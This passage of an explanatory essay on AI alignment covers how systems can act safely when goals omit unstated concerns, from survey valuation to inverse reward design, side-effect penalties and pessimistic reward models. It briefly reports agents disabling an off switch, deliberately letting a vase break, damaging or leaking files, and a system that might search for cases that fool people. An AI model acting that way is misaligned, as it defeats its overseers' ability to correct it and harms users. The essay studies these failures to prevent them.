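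The total was about $3 billion, or roughly $30 for each American household. Another team estimated that cancelled recreation in the Sound caused about $4 million in direct economic losses. If both figures are roughly right, a damage claim based only on visitors' losses would have left out more than 99% of what Americans said the spill had cost them. The study later appeared in a journal as *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003).

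Critics doubted that the dollar figures measured anything. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked shoppers in two malls what their households would pay for a plan to stop migratory waterfowl from dying in uncovered oil ponds. They told one group that the plan would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000, and a third 200,000.

| Birds saved | Average offer | Offer per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
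| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

Peter Diamond and colleagues found much the same with three American wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. People did not offer significantly more for the larger ones. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch suggested that people answering such surveys are paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, and that this satisfaction costs about the same whatever the size of the problem.

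It is reasonable for offers to rise more slowly than the number of birds. A household that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds can't pay $8,000 to save 200,000, and it may think of its offer as a fair share of the cost. But a limited budget doesn't explain why a hundred times as many birds should add only $8. Defenders of contingent valuation had a better explanation. The questionnaire had also described the birds as a share of the population, from "much less than 1%" for the smallest number to "about 2%" for the largest, so shoppers who paid attention to the percentages read about a very small share in all three versions.

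Richard Carson, who led the Alaska study, answered the wider criticism in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*. He notes that practitioners readily concede that a survey can produce answers that don't change with the amount being valued, but he disputes that this is typical. He cites more than 30 tests in which separate groups valued different amounts of something, and concludes that people usually offer more money for a larger amount. An article in *Choices* (1993) adds that economists have principled reasons for counting these losses, and that only a very poor record of measurement would justify leaving them out. It also notes that Exxon and the American Petroleum Institute commissioned studies critical of the method. The state of Alaska had paid for the study that Exxon disliked.

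The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys could count in damage claims. In 1993, the panel concluded that careful surveys could give courts a starting point. It wanted interviewers to question people in person, ask them to vote on a plan with a stated cost, remind them that they could spend the money on other things, let them give no answer, and check that they had understood. The panel would consider a survey unreliable if the results showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". Economists kept arguing about what counts as adequate. In *On the adequacy of scope test results*, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) disputed criteria that Desvousges and two others had proposed in 2012.

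Both sides could accept that the shoppers wanted fewer birds to die. They disagreed about how much the shoppers wanted this, which the survey measured badly. A developer who took the third group's answer at face value would value each bird at about a hundredth of what the first group's answer implied. A reward model trained on lopsided comparisons has a similar problem, as the third section explained. Surveys are therefore good for finding out whether people mind losing a background condition, but much less dependable for setting its weight.

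### Judging a life from outside it

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers choices whose results people can't picture beforehand. Suppose you could become a vampire. You can't know what it is like until you become one, and becoming one may change what you want. Your friends who have become vampires all recommend it, but they are judging by a vampire's tastes. Paul thinks that having a first child is a real choice of this kind. She argues that people can't make it rationally in the usual way, by comparing what life would be like for them with and without a child, though they may still choose to discover a new kind of life for its own sake.

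The same problem would affect a survey about permanently removing a child's capacity for boredom. Parents can't easily imagine a childhood without boredom. People whose capacity had already been removed could describe their lives and might be content, but perhaps only because they could no longer feel the boredom that would have made them complain.

People can judge some things without knowing what they are like. Paul grants that nobody needs to be eaten by sharks to know that it would be bad. A parent can also object to the procedure because it is irreversible, or because bored children invent games, without imagining the child's experience. Asking people for their reasons may therefore reveal more than asking for a verdict when an option is unprecedented. On Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, a parent would also use those reasons to reach a considered view later.

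The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a broader worry in 2018. Machine-learning systems often fail under distribution shift, and he sees no reason to expect human judgement to be different. He thinks people may judge sensibly only within a small range of situations, whose limits are hard to find, and answer more or less at random outside it. He imagines someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, whether it helps to save it first with no plan to resume it, and whether it matters if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game. Dai argues that keeping everything running isn't a safe answer either, because it might waste resources that could have done more good elsewhere.

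A system that composes imagined cases could make this problem worse. While trying to find out what people like best, it might in effect search for cases that fool them. Dai adds that a system sincerely trying to help could come up with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

Others who discussed the idea with Dai were less worried. They argued that people can notice that a case is strange, distrust their first reaction and reason it through, and that explicit reasoning has worked well in conditions very unlike those in which humans evolved. Gut reactions can also stop bad reasoning, as when someone recoils from their own theory of society because it calls for killing a whole class of people. Dai agreed that gut reactions and reasoning can check each other, but said that both can be wrong in the same direction, and he doubted that the check would hold against a powerful system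 looking for ways past it. Another critic asked how a person's values could be wrong when they are the standard for judging, and suggested that someone comparing two completely alien situations might be indifferent between them. Dai replied that people judge their mental picture of a situation, and may be unable to form one if the situation is too alien.

The waterfowl survey supports a mild version of Dai's worry. The shoppers' answers weren't random, since on average they would pay something to save the birds, and the case was only slightly unfamiliar. But the number of birds hardly affected their answers, which the researchers could see only by comparing groups. Anyone asking about imagined cases could run a similar check by giving different people versions that ought to get different answers, and other versions that ought to get the same one. They could also let people say that they can't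 judge. The NOAA panel wanted that option in every survey, but Reddy and colleagues' system offers only the labels good, unsafe and neutral, so a user who can't judge an episode would have to choose one of them.

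## How can a system act well while some concerns remain unknown?

Observation and questions will leave some concerns undiscovered, and a system often has to act before they are all found. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to limit the damage an incomplete goal can do. Most methods make the system hold back in some situations. They differ in what triggers this caution, and so in whether they can protect a concern that is represented in neither the goal nor the system's model of the world.

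### Treating the stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward function that works well on the dirt and grass she expects, but she doesn't think to mention lava. A robot that takes her function literally has no reason to avoid lava. The paper proposes that the robot should instead treat the function as evidence of what she wants, and take into account the environment she wrote it for.

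Their method assumes that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the training environment. The probability that a list of weights w is what Alice really wants is then

P(w | Alice's function) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees Alice's function. φ lists how much of each feature the robot would encounter in training if it followed her function, so w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were right. β measures how good a designer Alice is. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every function she could have written, so a candidate w does not become more probable just because it gives all behaviour a high score.

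If the training environment has no lava, the entry for lava in φ is 0 whichever reward function Alice writes. The weight on lava then affects neither e^(β w·φ) nor Z(w), so the robot's uncertainty about it doesn't change. The weight on a condition that is always intact in training also cancels, as it does in an ordinary reward model, so the robot's uncertainty about that weight doesn't change either. But inverse reward design keeps every set of weights that fits, while ordinary training produces only one.

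A robot that considers several candidate reward functions can still ignore the danger of lava if it maximises their average. If the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, the average is 0, and the robot will cross lava as readily as one that takes its reward function literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of candidates and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across that sample.

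### Lavaland

The experiments used simulated maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the simplest version, the robot had a ready-made feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava and did much better than one that followed the designer's reward function literally.

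In another version, two sensors agreed about every square in training but disagreed about some in the test. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised. The same caution would help the office assistant for which lost files and complaints always went together in training. The assistant would try to keep both low, as long as it could represent both.

The most important version had no feature for lava. The robot saw each square as 50 numbers, whose typical values depended on the terrain. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to 1,000 examples of target, dirt and grass, which were scored 1, 0.1 and −0.2 respectively. Many other sets of weights fitted these three terrains about as well but gave lava different scores, because its numbers were unfamiliar. Lava scored badly under the worst of these weights, so the robot went around it. The results were much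 like those of the simplest version.

The robot did worse when the numbers first went through a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava square as a target.

Inverse reward design can therefore protect a concern that nobody has represented, but only if the danger looks unusual in the robot's sensor data and the candidate rewards include something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a weighted sum of a square's red, green and blue values probably wouldn't be close enough. An assistant that sees only file names and sizes would find nothing unusual in an office without backups, so it would have no reason to be cautious. The method may work better for unprecedented options because they are more likely to look unusual.

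However, the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will need to ask its designer about such things. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) presents a version that asks. This version collects environments the robot encounters in use, and a person picks which of several reward functions works best in each. The robot plans cautiously until the answers have narrowed down the candidates. In simulation, it adapted quickly to features it had never seen.

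### Caution needs a reference point

Which option has the best worst case depends on what the system compares the options with. The third section described a choice between option A, which has quality 3 and keeps a background condition intact, and option B, which has quality 5 and breaks the condition. Suppose the system thinks the weight on the condition could be −10, 0 or 10. An option's score is its quality, plus this weight if the condition is intact.

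| Weight on the condition | A, raw score | B, raw score | A, compared with the familiar state | B, compared with the familiar state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −7 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 13 | 5 | 0 | −8 |
| Worst case | −7 | 5 | 0 | −8 |

B is the cautious choice on raw scores, because breaking the condition makes the score certain. The system would therefore break the condition because it didn't know whether the condition mattered. The last two columns subtract the score of the familiar state, which has quality 3 and the condition intact. A changes nothing, so it scores 0 whatever the weight is, while B might score 8 points below the familiar state. A is now the cautious choice, although the options and the possible weights are the same.

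Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The first was the robot's starting state, which makes a very uncertain robot stay where it is. The second was the average of what the robot would have encountered in training, and the third was a measure of how good the available routes were overall. The training average worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. The researchers expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

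Using the familiar state as the reference point assumes that this state is acceptable. That is reasonable for most background conditions, which people usually leave unmentioned because the conditions already hold. But if the condition were already broken in the familiar state, A's worst case would be −10 and B would be 2 points better for certain. The system would then leave the condition broken because repairing it seemed risky. The comparison also requires a feature that represents the condition. Without one, the system can compare only the quality scores of 3 and 5.

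### Penalising side effects

Designers can also leave the goal as it is and penalise the system for changing other things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how much that counts.

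A poor choice of baseline creates new problems. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent other people's changes too. In one test, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it. If the baseline is how the world would be if the agent had never acted, the agent may rescue a vase from the belt, collect its reward, and then put the vase back so that it breaks. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, as long as the agent also predicts delayed effects.

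Krakovna and colleagues measure d by relative reachability, which is the average reduction, across all possible states, in how easily the agent can reach each one. Suppose a room has three intact vases, so the agent could bring about any of eight combinations of broken and intact vases. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach four of the eight, so the penalty before multiplying by β is 0.5. If it breaks all three, it can't reach seven, and the penalty is 0.875. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for the first broken vase, so the agent has no reason to spare the others.

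Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions. The penalty for action a in state s is

sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

where Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could go on to earn under extra function i. The agent divides this by the total it could earn after doing nothing, multiplies the result by λ, and subtracts it from the task reward.

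The extra functions can be random. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one. Turner and colleagues found that five random functions were enough in one test. They penalise gains in this ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue most goals. But the version that learned without a model of its environment still disabled the switch, because its penalty missed most of the delayed effect.

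These methods don't need a list of concerns, which makes them promising for tacit ones. But the agent's description of the world must include whatever is at stake. If its description of an office leaves out backups, the agent can't distinguish deleting a file that has a backup from deleting one that doesn't. The penalties also measure what the agent can still do, which may differ from what people care about. An agent that reads someone's letters and puts them back can still reach every state it could before, so it would not be penalized for reading them.

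Side-effect penalties can also prevent changes that people want. Krakovna and colleagues want a robot to be able to break eggs for an omelette but not a vase in its way, and they rely on the size of the penalty, β, to separate the two. Suppose either breakage has a penalty of β, the omelette is worth 10 points, and going through the vase saves 12 points. The robot breaks the vase if β is below 12 and won't make the omelette if β is above 10, so no value of β gives the right behaviour in both cases.

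In the extreme case, Turner and colleagues' agent never finishes its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer earn any of the extra rewards. Finishing is therefore worth 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method, which still requires the designer to provide the baseline action and the extra reward functions.

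Even perfectly preserving everything the proxy omits can prevent improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any increase in a suitable proxy also increases true utility. In their example, a recommendation service starts with diversity and well-being at 7 each and revenue and engagement at 1 each, which uses all its resources. A robot that may not change diversity or well-being can't raise utility above 16, although 20 was possible.

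### Pessimistic reward models

Developers of language models can apply similar caution during feedback training. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called PET, which starts with an ordinary reward model. PET then retrains the model to lower the scores of the answers it rates highest, relative to the answers of a fixed reference model, while still requiring it to predict the raters' choices.

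In the example with A and B, the raters' choices are consistent with any weight on the condition, so this retraining can raise the weight without making the reward model worse at predicting those choices. If A is the reference answer, B's lead over A is 2 minus the weight, so a weight just over 2 puts A ahead and prevents the mistake, even though the true weight is 10. In this ideal case, nobody needs to know about the concern, but the reward model must be able to tell an intact answer from a broken one.

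Xu and colleagues tested PET on summary writing with a small language model, and had another language model compare the summaries with ones written by people. When they optimised the small model against an ordinary reward model without limiting how far it could drift, its summaries won only 7.2% of comparisons. With the pessimistic reward model, they won 40.8%, barely more than the 40.2% achieved by the standard method, which uses an ordinary reward model and penalises drift.

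*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, a method that splits preference comparisons into separate parts and trains a model on each. PEPO favours answers that score well even under the model that scores them lowest. With a Llama model, PEPO's answers beat the original model's 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other cautious methods.

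This kind of caution depends on the models disagreeing. They may disagree about something the data measure poorly, but if a condition never varies in the data, none of them learns anything about it. Because they share a starting model, they will probably all treat that condition the same way. If they all ignore lost files, they will agree, and the system will treat that agreement as confidence.

Both methods are guaranteed to produce a result nearly as good as any behaviour that the data cover well, but little is guaranteed about behaviour the data don't cover. PET's guarantee also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. PEPO's guarantee applies to a simplified setting with a fixed list of prompts and answers, and the number of comparisons it needs grows with e^R, where R is the largest possible score. If R is 10, e^R is about 22,000.

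### Asking before irreversible steps

A system can also ask for permission before it does anything it can't undo. It shouldn't rely only on its own goal to decide when to ask. Suppose that, for the user, the space freed by deleting a file is worth 5 points, losing an irreplaceable file is worth -100, and answering a question is worth -1. The system should ask once the chance that the file is irreplaceable exceeds about 1%. But if its goal omits lost files, it counts the loss as 0 and never sees a reason to ask.

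Requiring the assistant to ask the user before any irreversible step avoids this problem. The assistant only has to know what its action will do, and the user can decide whether it matters. The rule is also useful for unprecedented options. For example, an assistant can recognize that permanently removing a child's capacity for boredom is irreversible without knowing how parents feel about boredom.

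Agents often don't know what their actions will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Overwriting and other writes accounted for 44%, deletion for 39%, and leaked secrets for 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. The study concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise the effects of an agent's actions on files or recover from harmful ones. Recovery is sometimes impossible, because a leaked password can't be made secret again.

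In the tests described earlier, agents also seldom asked about a missing constraint, so it may be safer to build the rule into the surrounding software. For example, a file system could keep deleted files for a month whatever the agent intended, which would make deletion reversible without anyone having to answer a question. Such safeguards don't help with harm that builds up from steps that each seem reversible, such as the thousands of car journeys that spoiled the quiet street.

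### Correcting the goal over time

Some omissions become apparent only when people use a system. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and got caught in it. They note that this problem emerged only after the product reached Asia.

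Developers can correct the goal after such a discovery. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated correction can also prevent the losses described in their two theorems on omitted attributes, if people update the proxy goal often enough. At each update, the proxy should contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where a little more of the limited resources would add the most utility.

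In their recommendation example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. At the start, this is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so revenue and engagement make a good proxy. When all four attributes reach 5, every sensitivity is 1/10, so a developer who checks then will know to stop. A developer who checks much later may find that the gains are gone.

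The guarantee holds only if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps to raise one in the proxy. Without that condition, the best guaranteed result comes from switching the robot off immediately. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy, and it must not stop them from updating it. People also need to know at each update which attributes matter most to them.

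People can often meet this last condition even for tacit concerns. For example, people don't mention the air in a room until it starts to get stuffy. Updating can therefore protect a concern that nobody represented at the start, if people notice the loss in time to correct it. Updating won't help with a gas they can't smell or a loss that happens all at once.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get the best result by combining updates with a limit on side effects. At each update, the robot may change only the most and least sensitive attributes. In the example, it could first trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, which raises utility from 16 to 18. It could then do the same with well-being and engagement, which raises utility to 20. But the robot can trade diversity and well-being only if the designer names them, so this version requires people to know about every attribute that matters.

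Correcting a system doesn't undo what it has already done. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tested whether developers could restore an agent's earlier instructions after changing them. The restored agent matched the original as closely as two runs of the original matched each other (a score of 0.95 in both cases), but restoring it could not take back answers users had already received. Turner and colleagues designed their penalty with this in mind, since correcting a factory robot's goal does little good after the robot has broken the equipment.

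### Filling the gaps in a contract

People who hire other people can't state every concern either. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't cover every circumstance. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that law and culture fill many of the gaps with implied terms. For example, a homeowner who hires a builder to enlarge her kitchen doesn't need to tell him not to block the only fire exit. He should know this from the customs of his trade, and if he blocks it anyway, a court could hold him responsible.

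*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that a complete contract with a language model would have to define the right action and reward for every possible input and output, which nobody can do. Lawyers deal with the same problem with general standards. *Law Informs Code* (2022) suggests that developers could train models to apply standards such as "reasonable" and "material" and use those models as components of many AI systems.

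A standard like this could protect a constraint nobody thought to list, since most current language models would identify blocking a fire exit as unreasonable. They have already learned many of the customs a builder relies on. But unlike the builder, who can see the exit, an AI agent has only the information its tools report, which may omit a crucial fact.

The builder also has a reason to respect implied terms, because he may have to pay if a court rules against him. An AI system doesn't pay damages itself. Courts could make the developer or the business using the system pay, which would give them a reason to test and correct it. But liability affects the system's behavior only if they change it, and usually only after someone has noticed the harm and brought a case.

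Courts can also take a long time to fill a gap, as they did with wiretapping. Lessig's worm shows that the original agreement sometimes doesn't contain an answer. An unprecedented option has no customs to guide it, so a system that filled the gap itself would be making a new rule on people's behalf. If the step is irreversible, the system should not take it until people have had a chance to decide.
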